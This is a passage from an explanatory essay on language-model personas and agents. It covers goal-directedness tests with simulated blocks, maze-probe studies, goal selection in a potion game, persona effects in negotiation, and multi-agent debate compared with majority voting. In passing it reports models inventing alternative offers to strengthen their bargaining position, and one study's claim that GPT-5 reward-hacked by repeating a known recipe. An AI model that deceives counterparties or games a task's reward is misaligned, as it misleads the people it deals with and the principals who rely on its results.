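To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are five blocks and two random ones make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. The model's accuracy in the smaller job predicts a tower of 17.25 cm, but the towers it actually builds average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is

(16.5 − 15.0) / (17.25 − 15.0) = 1.5 / 2.25 ≈ 0.67

So the model achieved two thirds of the improvement over chance that its measuring skill allowed. Someone who knew the exact heights would average 17.5 cm, but the formula excludes the 0.25 cm shortfall caused by the model's limited measuring ability.

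The other tasks follow the same pattern with more abilities involved.

| Task | Goal | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
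| Plan and execute | Find such an arrangement and build it | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, find an arrangement and build it | All of the above |

The tasks that involve building the two equal towers also test whether the model can recover from disruption. The program has a 20% chance of replacing the model's action with a random one, and a 20% chance of adding an unrelated Wikipedia passage to its report on the blocks.

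### Less care inside a larger task

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per setting. Most models were not fully goal-directed, even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built a tower without taking any more. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be, and the tower was not the best one possible.

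Long prompts can make models less accurate, but Everitt and colleagues checked whether this explained the decline and ruled it out. They also found that goal-directedness differs from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only task, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. It therefore scored lower on goal-directedness than models that were worse at building but performed equally well in both settings.

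The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks kept collapsing and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model, at least in tasks with simulated blocks.

#### Motivating prompts

Everitt and colleagues tested whether prompting could get Gemini 2.0 Flash to use more of its ability when building two-block towers. In one condition, the system prompt told the model to "really go for it". In another, the prompt said that its answer didn't matter and there was no reason to bother. Encouragement improved the towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks, but the encouraged model still fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

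The two prompts may not be exact opposites, because telling a model that the answer is unimportant partly withdraws the goal, while encouraging it means urging more effort towards the same goal. A model that measures less after being told the answer is unimportant may therefore be following instructions. The results also come from one of the two most goal-directed models, and a model that starts with a lower score might respond differently.

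#### What the measure assumes

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of ability. It assumes that the model understands how the smaller jobs fit together, because otherwise poor planning would look like lack of effort. The logs mostly support this, although in three of the four tasks the models needed prompting to realise that their first arrangement might not be the best. The formula also assumes that a short job requires less goal-directedness than a long one. If a model is careless even when it only has to measure one block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high.

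A low score indicates weak pursuit only of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and either habit would conflict with measuring a block nine times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who weigh any explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy.

The study did not test a persona, and adding one would complicate the estimate of ability. Suppose the prompt describes a careless builder, and the model measures sloppily in both the smaller job and the tower task. From the smaller job, researchers might then predict a tower of only 16.5 cm. If the model builds one that tall, its score rises from 0.67 in the invented example to 1, although the tower is no taller than before. To avoid this, researchers would have to estimate ability from a plain prompt and use that estimate for every persona.

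### Looking for the goal in a model's activations

A model sometimes fails because it has the wrong information about its surroundings, even though its actions would make sense if that information were right. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to identify such cases with activation probes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, move through mazes of up to 15 × 15 squares one step at a time. The prompt always contained the full map, so the model did not have to explore or remember anything.

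The model made more wrong moves in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the structure of the task. However, objects that often serve as goals elsewhere could distract it. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that were not optimal were towards the key.

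Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association. A detailed biography may contain many details that affect the model in the same way, and the patient who died in Vos's biography may be one.

To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe on its activations just before it began to reason. The probe correctly identified about 70% of the squares. It placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, but was worse at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures happened because the model represented the maze inaccurately rather than because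 it lacked goal-directedness.

That conclusion may be too strong. In an open maze, two of the four directions are often equally good, so moving the goal by a square or two can easily turn a wrong move into a right one. Some errors would therefore also count as optimal on a randomly distorted map, and the 58% means little without that comparison. The real map also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall, with 87% of moves optimal on it and 82.5% on the decoded map. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded map's figure above the real map's, but it also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

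Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves from its activations. It got the next move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat because real paths often continue in the same direction, but the activations still seem to contain a rough plan.

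It is less clear whether the model uses this information. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the positions of the map or just before the answer. Replacing them in one layer, at the positions where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The probes therefore show that the activations contain information about the goal, but not that the model's moves depend on the particular information the probes read.

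### Choosing a goal as a student would

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the goal and the models only had to pursue it. People also choose their own goals, and a convincing simulation of a person would need to make similar choices. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions.

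The game had six potions, each with a fixed secret recipe of two or four ingredients in the right order. Players first completed 12 practice rounds with assigned potions. In each of the next 144 rounds, they chose a potion, tried a recipe and found out whether it worked. Some recipes shared hidden parts, so solving one could help with another. The game ended with a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones. The human players were university students who earned nothing extra for learning the recipes, so their efforts to learn were mostly voluntary. Each model played a text version 50 times, with the record of earlier rounds in the prompt.

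People tended to work through the potions, learn more of the recipes over time and then practise them in turn. GPT-5 usually found one recipe that worked and repeated it. It was right in 87% of the rounds with free choice, but in only 22% of the test questions on the six potions, whereas people were right in 40% and 64%. Molinaro and colleagues measured the variety of a player's choices by their entropy:

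H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of rounds in which the player chose a given potion. An entropy of H is equivalent to choosing e^H potions equally often. People averaged 1.67, which corresponds to about 5.3 of the six potions, and GPT-5 averaged 0.12, or about 1.1.

Molinaro and colleagues then added a persona to the prompt for three of the models. The persona began "You are a university student participating in a psychology study to earn course credit" and told the model to do its best and respond as a typical participant would. The table shows averages without and with this persona.

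| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of goals (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 → 1.56 | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Chose the same potion as in the last round | 54% | 53% → 33% | 93% → 95% | 94% → 94% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% → 55% | 93% → 92% | 88% → 87% |
| Full cycles through the six potions | 1.98 | 1.56 → 10.28 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
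| Correct in free-choice rounds | 40% | 70% → 77% | 87% → 88% | 68% → 68% |
| Correct in the surprise test, six potions | 64% | 99% → 98% | 22% → 23% | 19% → 20% |

The persona made almost no difference to GPT-5 and Qwen, but it made Gemini's behavior mostly less human-like. Without the persona, Gemini repeated a potion and cycled through the whole set about as often as people did, but with it, Gemini cycled through the set five times as often as people.

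Asking the models to reason step by step had a larger effect on Qwen, raising its entropy from 0.20 to 0.73, which was still far below the human average. GPT-5 became even more repetitive when it reasoned. The main results stayed much the same under two different framings of the game, one about acrobatic moves and one with invented words.

The experiment has some limits as a test of personas. All 50 runs used the same short description, which gave the model no information about how students differ from one another. The instruction to "do your best" also did not specify whether that meant brewing as many potions as possible or learning all the recipes. Molinaro and colleagues call repeating a known recipe reward hacking, but it is a sensible way to brew many potions, and the instructions never set learning as the goal. Students bring other motives to a long game, such as curiosity and boredom,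 and mentioning students in the prompt did not reproduce the effects of those motives.

A second game by Molinaro and colleagues shows why persistence is an imperfect sign of goal-directedness. Players scored a point for each net they filled with one kind of sea animal, and they lost the contents if they switched to another kind. Switching was sometimes worth the loss. GPT-5 stuck with its first choice for longer than people did and filled fewer nets on average (36.7 compared with 38.6). Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. Persisting with a subgoal can hurt progress toward the main goal, so a test that rewards rebuilding a fallen tower might overrate models that persist too long. Without a student persona, Gemini 2.5 Pro played this game much as people did, though it may have seen the published human data in training.

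### Negotiating with a persona

The student persona barely changed which goals most models chose, but personas can greatly affect how a model pursues a goal set by someone else. This is easy to measure in negotiations, because the outcome is a price.

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built a set of bargaining games and had GPT-4 play against itself. When they prompted one player to fake desperation and beg for more, its payoff improved by 20% against a player with ordinary instructions. They also tried prompting a player to be cunning and insult its opponent. In a game about dividing $100, the cunning player got the larger share in 82% of the games with a winner. But its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the persona, because some games ended with no agreement and neither player got anything.

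*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) extended the buying and selling game to six models and seven conditions, including one with no persona, for a total of 1,737 games. The seller's item cost 40 units of an invented currency to make, and the buyer was willing to pay at most 60. Each knew only their own figure. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer if it was below.

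| Persona | Win rate as seller | Average price as seller | Win rate as buyer | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 55.96 | 63% | 46.38 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.08 | 62% | 47.04 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.57 | 55% | 49.04 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.50 | 61% | 46.74 |
| No persona | 33% | 47.54 | 48% | 50.99 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.88 | 42% | 52.39 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.63 | 44% | 52.33 |

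The effects were large, especially for sellers. A competitive seller got about 12 units more than an altruistic one, in a game where the seller's cost and the buyer's limit were only 20 units apart. The choice of model mattered as much, with sellers played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet winning 68% of their games and those played by Gemini 1.5 Flash winning 5%.

It is less clear that the character caused these differences. The competitive buyer's prompt also included a goal instruction, to spend as little as possible, which was already the buyer's goal in the game. The altruistic persona conflicted with the rules, because it valued the other side's interests while the rules told the seller to get the highest price. A low price counts as a failure in the game even when it is what an altruist would consider a success. The experiment therefore measures how models resolve a conflict between two instructions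 more than how well an altruistic person negotiates.

At least one prompt also contradicted the player's role. In an example from the paper, the desperate seller has instructions to beg so that it can spend less, which only makes sense for a buyer. This may be why desperation lowered the average price by about 4 units for buyers but did not raise it for sellers.

#### Closing a deal and profiting from it

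A win rate can also hide the cost of failed negotiations. A negotiator's expected gain depends on two quantities:

expected gain = probability of a deal × average gain per deal

In a hypothetical example, a friendly negotiator who closes 90% of deals for an average gain of 45 has an expected gain of 40.5 per negotiation. A pushy one who closes 60% for an average gain of 60 has an expected gain of 36, even though it gains more per closed deal on average.

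For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini and the resulting agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. Another model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often but claimed less of the value in their deals, while agents with more dominant prompts claimed more. In negotiations over several issues, such as a job offer, the warmer agents still earned more points overall because fewer of their negotiations failed.

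This is compatible with the poor results of the cooperative persona in Jeon and colleagues' game. When price is the only issue, one side's gain is the other's loss, but with several issues both sides can gain by trading concessions, and they miss those gains if the negotiation fails. However, the participants in the competition wrote their own prompts, and people who wrote warm ones may also have included better advice on preparation or tactics. The correlation with warmth is therefore weaker evidence than a controlled comparison that changes only the persona.

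Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting agents' warmth and dominance to chosen levels, such as 50 out of 100, and pairing every combination with every other. They caution that a step from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80, and that results may differ between models. They also expect AI agents to keep to a persona more consistently than people do, because an opponent's hostility affects the agents less.

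Simulated freight negotiations give some reason to doubt that last point. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) compared carriers played by language models with rule-based carriers. The models' opening offers were close to the ones their personas specified, and cooperative carriers reached agreement 99.7% of the time. But models playing hardliners agreed more often than the rule-based carriers did, apparently because they sometimes accepted offers past their walk-away point. The paper presents this as a sign of genuine agency. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes chat models inclined to agree, as it seems to have done with the residents of Smallville.

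A persona can change the price a model negotiates, but none of these results shows that the models bargain as people do. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that active listening and empathetic questions accounted for 30% of the strategies people used, but less than 5% of those used by any of the small OpenAI models it tested. Some of the models also invented alternative offers to strengthen their position.

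### Task agents in 2026

The block experiments used models from early 2025, before agents could work on one task for many hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest METR can reliably measure with its current tasks. The definition of a time horizon doesn't require the model to have a human persona.

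The goal-directedness scores from early 2025 are a poor guide to current agents, because a model that became careless whenever a task grew larger would probably not complete tasks as long as these agents do. The new horizon figures do not replace those scores, because a longer horizon can come from greater ability, better use of that ability, or a better scaffold.

Models that improve at assigned tasks may not improve at choosing goals. Molinaro and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 use a web browser to play the potion game on a copy of the website that the students had used. The model got the same instructions as the students, without the student persona. It chose two-ingredient potions 93% of the time and was right in only 27% of the free-choice rounds, because it tended to repeat the same recipes whether or not they had worked.

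Developers can also train a model to pursue a particular goal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to bargain as a buyer. Against sellers with no assigned persona, the trained model earned an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The trained model had practised this kind of bargaining and GPT-5.4 had not, so the gap is weak evidence about their general abilities. It does suggest that GPT-5.4 could have saved much more money, and giving it the competitive persona in the same game would show how much of that saving a prompt could achieve.

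## Experiments on debate between personas

Personas in a debate usually share the goal of a correct answer, unlike personas in a negotiation, who want different outcomes. Designers hope that each persona will notice something the others miss. For example, Hanneke Vos might discuss her patient with a radiologist and a family doctor before she orders a test. One model can write all three characters in a single reply, or three instances of a model can each write one character and read what the other two wrote.

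### One model writing several characters

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, developed the single-reply form, which they call Solo Performance Prompting. Their prompt contains two worked examples and takes the model through three steps:

1. The model lists the participants that the task needs. An "AI Assistant" always leads, and the model chooses the others itself.
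2. Each participant contributes what it knows about the task.
3. The Assistant drafts an answer, asks the others for criticism and revises the draft until they are all satisfied.

In one task, GPT-4 had to write a story that included the answers to five or ten trivia questions. For a question about the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album, GPT-4 added a "Jay Chou Fan" to the participants, and the fan named the song before the Assistant began the story. With ten questions, the stories contained 84.7% of the answers, compared with 77.0% for a plain request. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 57.7% to 68.3%, although asking for step-by-step reasoning without personas reached 65.8%. The weaker models GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 did not benefit. Wang and colleagues compare this to human development, because children start to role-play only at age two or three.

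Like any persona, the fan can only help the model use what it has already learned. His contribution also put the song's title into the text before the story began. An instruction to answer the trivia questions first might have worked equally well. The step-by-step prompt did not test this, because it told the model to plan the story.

### Separate instances that exchange answers

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) popularized the other form, multi-agent debate. Several instances of one model first answer a question independently. The program then shows each instance the others' answers and asks for an updated response, for one or more rounds.

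In one of their examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first instance guessed a total of 225 gems, while the second correctly calculated 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading this, the first instance corrected the number of rubies but still got the emeralds wrong, giving a total of 560. It accepted 595 in the next round. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every instance was wrong at first and the debate still ended with the right answer.

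When Du and colleagues had three instances of ChatGPT debate for two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic was 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 69.0% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the figures were 85.0%, 77.0% and 81.0%, and the gap between debate and majority vote was well within the margin of error. They reported no majority vote for factual questions. The votes they did report probably counted three answers, whereas three instances produce six answers in two rounds.

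These instances were identical copies without personas, and their answers differed only because a model picks its words partly at random. The experiment therefore tested the exchange of answers, not whether personas improve it.

### Why the comparison needs a majority vote

A debate generates many answers, and having many answers is an advantage even if nobody reads them. Suppose that a model answers a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time. If a program collects five independent answers and takes the more common one, the result is correct whenever at least three of the five are correct:

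P(correct majority) = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

If each answer has a 60% chance of being correct, a majority vote over five independent answers raises accuracy to 68% without any debate, and a vote over nine raises it to 73%. If five debaters reached 68%, a researcher who compared them with a single answer would wrongly attribute the eight-point gain to the debate.

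How much majority voting improves accuracy without debate depends on the questions. On a question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, a vote among five answers lowers accuracy to 32%. If a model has an average accuracy of 60% because it always gets the same 60% of questions right, voting changes nothing. Researchers therefore can't calculate the gain from the average accuracy and have to run the vote. A debate with three instances and three rounds generates nine answers, so the matching control is a majority vote over nine independent answers.

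### A matched comparison across 23 models

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng published such a comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026), covering 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters and more than 5,500 runs. They chose fairly small models because the best models already get almost everything right on common tests, which leaves little for debate to improve.

Four of the five tasks had 100 problems each, with answers that a program could check: arithmetic, GSM8K, the school and university questions of MMLU, and CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge). In the fifth task, the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and a panel of other models checked the claims against reference articles. The table shows averages over all 23 models for debates with three instances and three rounds.

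| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Biographies (share of verifiable claims that were right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 91.2% | 87.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% | 54.6% |
| Debate | 91.5% | 91.2% | 76.5% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| Nine independent answers | 90.6% | 91.0% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 64.6% |
| Debate between personas | 90.0% | 88.5% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 51.8% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, but it did not beat the majority vote. The vote won by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA, and the differences on the other three checkable tasks were indistinguishable from zero. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, because every instance reads the others' answers in each round.

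The nine-point lead of the independent biographies is harder to interpret. Ferreira and colleagues couldn't choose a biography by majority vote, so they pooled the claims from all nine, and one bad draft counts for less among nine biographies than among the three that a debate produces.

During the debates, instances switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams made up of different models, average accuracy rose from 84.6% with a vote on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed about the same through the fifth round. Generating more independent answers helps at least as much as reading other instances' answers and takes less computation.

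Ferreira and colleagues tested mixed teams more widely because different models might make different mistakes. Across 80 teams of three models, debate scored 1.04 points lower than a vote over nine answers from the same three models. The result was nearly the same on a second set of problems. Teams of stronger models did better, whether or not they debated.

#### Two technical faults

The first version of these results was less favourable to debate because the scoring program counted blank answers as mistakes. The reasoning models wrote so much that after a few rounds the transcript filled the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, and left no room for an answer. In debates between seven instances of Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of the final answers on three of the tasks were blank. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with a larger window,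 debate trailed the vote by an average of 0.06 points, down from 1.84.

The opposite fault occurred on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A length limit was cutting off some models in the middle of their reasoning, and debate appeared to lead the vote by 3.2 points. The limit hurt the independent answers more, since a debater can fall back on a conclusion that another instance has reached. Without the limit, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%. Published differences of two or three points between debate and voting deserve some suspicion if the researchers did not check for faults like these.

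#### What the personas cost

The last row of the table shows debates in which each debater had a different persona from a list of 50 unconventional ones, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans (paradoxical riddles). These debates scored lower than debates without personas on every task.

Perhaps such characters are too different to understand one another. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues measured the variety of a team. They had each model turn the persona descriptions into vectors and computed the determinant of the table of similarities between them. For three personas with the same similarity s between each pair, it is

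D = (1 − s)² (1 + 2s)

Three unrelated personas, with a similarity of 0, score 1; three with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.5; and three near-duplicates, with a similarity of 0.9, score 0.03. Ferreira and colleagues ranked all 19,600 possible trios for each model and tested eleven of them, from the most redundant to the most varied.

The most redundant trios lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA compared with a debate without personas. More varied trios did as well or slightly better, but even the most varied lowered accuracy on average. Ferreira and colleagues call this a "persona tax" and suggest that playing any role uses up capacity that a small model needs for the task. In support, they found that the loss tended to be smaller in more capable models, and that the length of a persona's description explained less than 9% of the differences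 between personas.

The content of the personas may be a simpler explanation. The most redundant trios consisted of near-identical evaluators who judge everything by a single metric, and playing such a character faithfully can mean overlooking things. Ferreira and colleagues had also written 50 more ordinary personas, such as a "meticulous analyst", but used them only for early calibration. The results are therefore good evidence against using eccentric personas in debates, but weaker evidence about using expert personas such as a cardiologist, a radiologist and a family doctor. Still, the experiments on expert personas for single answers give little reason to expect a large benefit from using experts in debates.

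A few other details make the size of the tax uncertain. One model, Ministral-3-8B, fell from 72% to 39% on CommonsenseQA when its debaters had personas, and excluding it reduces the average loss on that test from 4.4 points to about 3.1. The persona debates also used a slightly different randomness setting from the debates without personas. This made no difference to majority votes, but the study reports no such check for debates. In the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, the persona debate beat the majority vote by four questions out of 100 on MMLU and by two on CommonsenseQA. This suggests the tax may not apply to much larger models, though one model is weak evidence.

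Personas can also affect how readily a group agrees. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025), agents labelled passages of text for social research. Their personas and temperature settings affected consensus, but accuracy improved very little. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which teams that mixed "stubborn" and "suggestible" agents beat uniform teams on reasoning tasks. These traits describe how readily an agent gives up its answer, which may matter more in a debate than its assigned profession.

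### Correct answers abandoned under disagreement

Du and colleagues had noticed that their instances were "agreeable", and that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) examined the harm this agreeableness can do. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each team's majority vote before the debate with its vote after two rounds. The table shows five of the teams.

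| Team | CommonsenseQA, before → after | MMLU, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

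All ten teams did worse on CommonsenseQA after debating, though some by less than a point. Seven did worse on MMLU and four on GSM8K. This comparison should favour debate, since the vote after the debate followed more computation than the vote before it.

Wynn and colleagues traced the losses to agents that dropped correct answers. An agent was most likely to do so when neither of the others agreed with it. Changing one's answer in that position can be reasonable, however. Suppose that three equally good agents each answer a yes/no question correctly 60% of the time, and two of them disagree with the third. The probability that the third is right is

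(0.6 × 0.4²) / (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.096 / 0.240 = 0.4

The outvoted agent should give in, even though it will abandon a correct answer 40% of the time by doing so. Abandoned correct answers therefore don't prove that a debate has gone wrong. The fall in the team's accuracy is better evidence, because the first vote already followed the majority. If agents had given in only to majorities, the result of the vote would not have changed, so they must also have given in to bad arguments from a minority.

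To counter the agents' tendency to agree with each other, Wynn and colleagues told them that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that their goal was to maximise their payoff. With this instruction, the agents did not abandon significantly fewer correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. They were presumably already trying to answer correctly, and the instruction gave them no better way to recognise a bad argument.

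In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, corrections outnumbered harmful changes by almost two to one. Most of their models are newer, which may explain the difference. But on CommonsenseQA, their mixed teams also got slightly worse after the second round.

#### Debates about logic puzzles

Debate has looked much more useful on problems where an agent can check another agent's solution. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles whose characters are knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel says she has the same role as Violet, and Violet says Rachel is telling the truth. The agents have to work out everyone's role from these statements, two more, and the hint that there is exactly one spy.

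Each agent first proposed a full solution. The agents then discussed one character at a time, and each could revise its view of that character after the discussion. At the end, the team voted on each role. For puzzles with four characters, the share solved completely rose from 17.3% at the first vote to 69.3% after the debate. For eight characters, it rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

Some of this gain may not come from debate. A stronger model, such as GPT-5, settled tied votes. In a four-character puzzle, each agent also had at least eight more turns to think, and Wu and colleagues did not compare the result with a vote over equally many independent attempts. The first vote was also a poor baseline. The average agent alone solved 35.3% of the four-character puzzles, twice the team's rate in that vote, because voting on each role separately lets two weak agents outvote a strong one and can produce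 a combination that no agent proposed.

The tie-breaker cannot explain why the individual agents' accuracy rose to 77.1%, so either the discussion or the extra time to think must have helped them. Discussion is a plausible cause here because an agent that failed to find a solution can still test a proposed one against the characters' statements. When unsure of a fact, by contrast, an agent can only rely on its own memory.

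Wu and colleagues found that the strength of the models mattered most, while mixing different models brought modest gains. Agents that started in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, its members seldom changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in just 3.6% in one of the teams. These rare corrections contributed more to the final accuracy than any other kind of change.

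A persona might help an agent resist a wrong majority. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) studied conformity in groups of models and found that it varied with the size of the majority and the length of the interaction. More fully developed personas and a reflection step showed promise in reducing it. If Vos's prompt described her as slow to change a diagnosis, she might be more likely to keep a correct one when others disagree, but she would also be slower to correct a mistake.

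### Whether partisan debaters keep their positions

When a question has no agreed answer, researchers may want the debaters to keep disagreeing. A simulated voter who becomes a moderate after a few rounds is of little use for studying how real partisans argue.

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld et al., 2024) staged political debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a "Default" agent with no party, whose views represented the model's own leaning. All three repeatedly rated their attitudes from 0 to 10. When the Default agent favoured one side, the partisan on the other side gave up much of its position and moved towards its opponent. When the Default agent favoured neither side, the partisans tended to meet in the middle.

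When Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the Default agent, the two partisans still shifted towards the model's own leaning. The shift therefore didn't depend on the Default agent swaying them, as a third person might in a human discussion. Ordinary conformity would have drawn two equally firm partisans towards a point between them, so the one-sided movement suggests that the model's leaning affected how it played both characters.

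In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in newer experiments. Their Republican agents gradually moved towards the position of a Neutral agent, while the Democratic and Neutral agents stayed fairly stable. The pattern held across several models, including Llama and Gemma, and they suspect it comes from the models' architecture or training. The Neutral agent's position may reflect the model's own leaning, in which case the Republican agents were drifting towards the default Assistant's politics. But they would also move this way if the Neutral agent were simply persuasive, so the test without a third party remains the clearer evidence.

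The personas in these debates changed their opinions but kept their identities. Baltaji and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, assigned nationalities to their agents and found that in about one of every 2,000 interactions, an agent presented itself as having a different nationality from the one in its prompt. This mostly happened just after another agent had mentioned a country that nobody in the group represented, and in those cases the last message influenced the reply more than the persona instruction did.

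After a discussion, agents also reported opinions that they had not held before it and that nobody had expressed during it. Conformity cannot explain these opinions, which may just be random variation between samples. Surprisingly, agents were less consistent when instructed to argue for their own opinions, possibly because arguing produces more text about opposing views, which the model has to process along with a persona description that stays the same length. Personas can also drift without an opponent in one-to-one conversations, which likewise grow longer with every turn.

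### Societies of thought

Reasoning models may have made some staged debates unnecessary. Their chains of thought often contain questions, objections and changes of mind, as a discussion does. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this resemblance helps explain why the models reason well.

They collected reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems and compared it with the output of closely related models that had no reasoning training. A judge model looked for four kinds of conversational behaviour: answering one's own questions, shifting to another perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciliation. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's texts were 34.5 percentage points more likely than those of its counterpart DeepSeek-V3 to contain self-answered questions, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a shift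 of perspective. The behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

The judge then divided each text among "perspectives" and rated their personalities and expertise. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven perspectives, including an imaginative writer who proposed new phrasings and a strict checker who objected that "deep-seated" was not in the original. The judge found only one perspective in DeepSeek-V3's attempt.

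Kim and colleagues validated the judge on transcripts of public debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can separate real speakers, but not how it treats one person who thinks aloud, proposes a phrase and then rejects it. Transcripts of people solving problems alone would have been a useful control, because each has only one speaker.

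#### The steering evidence

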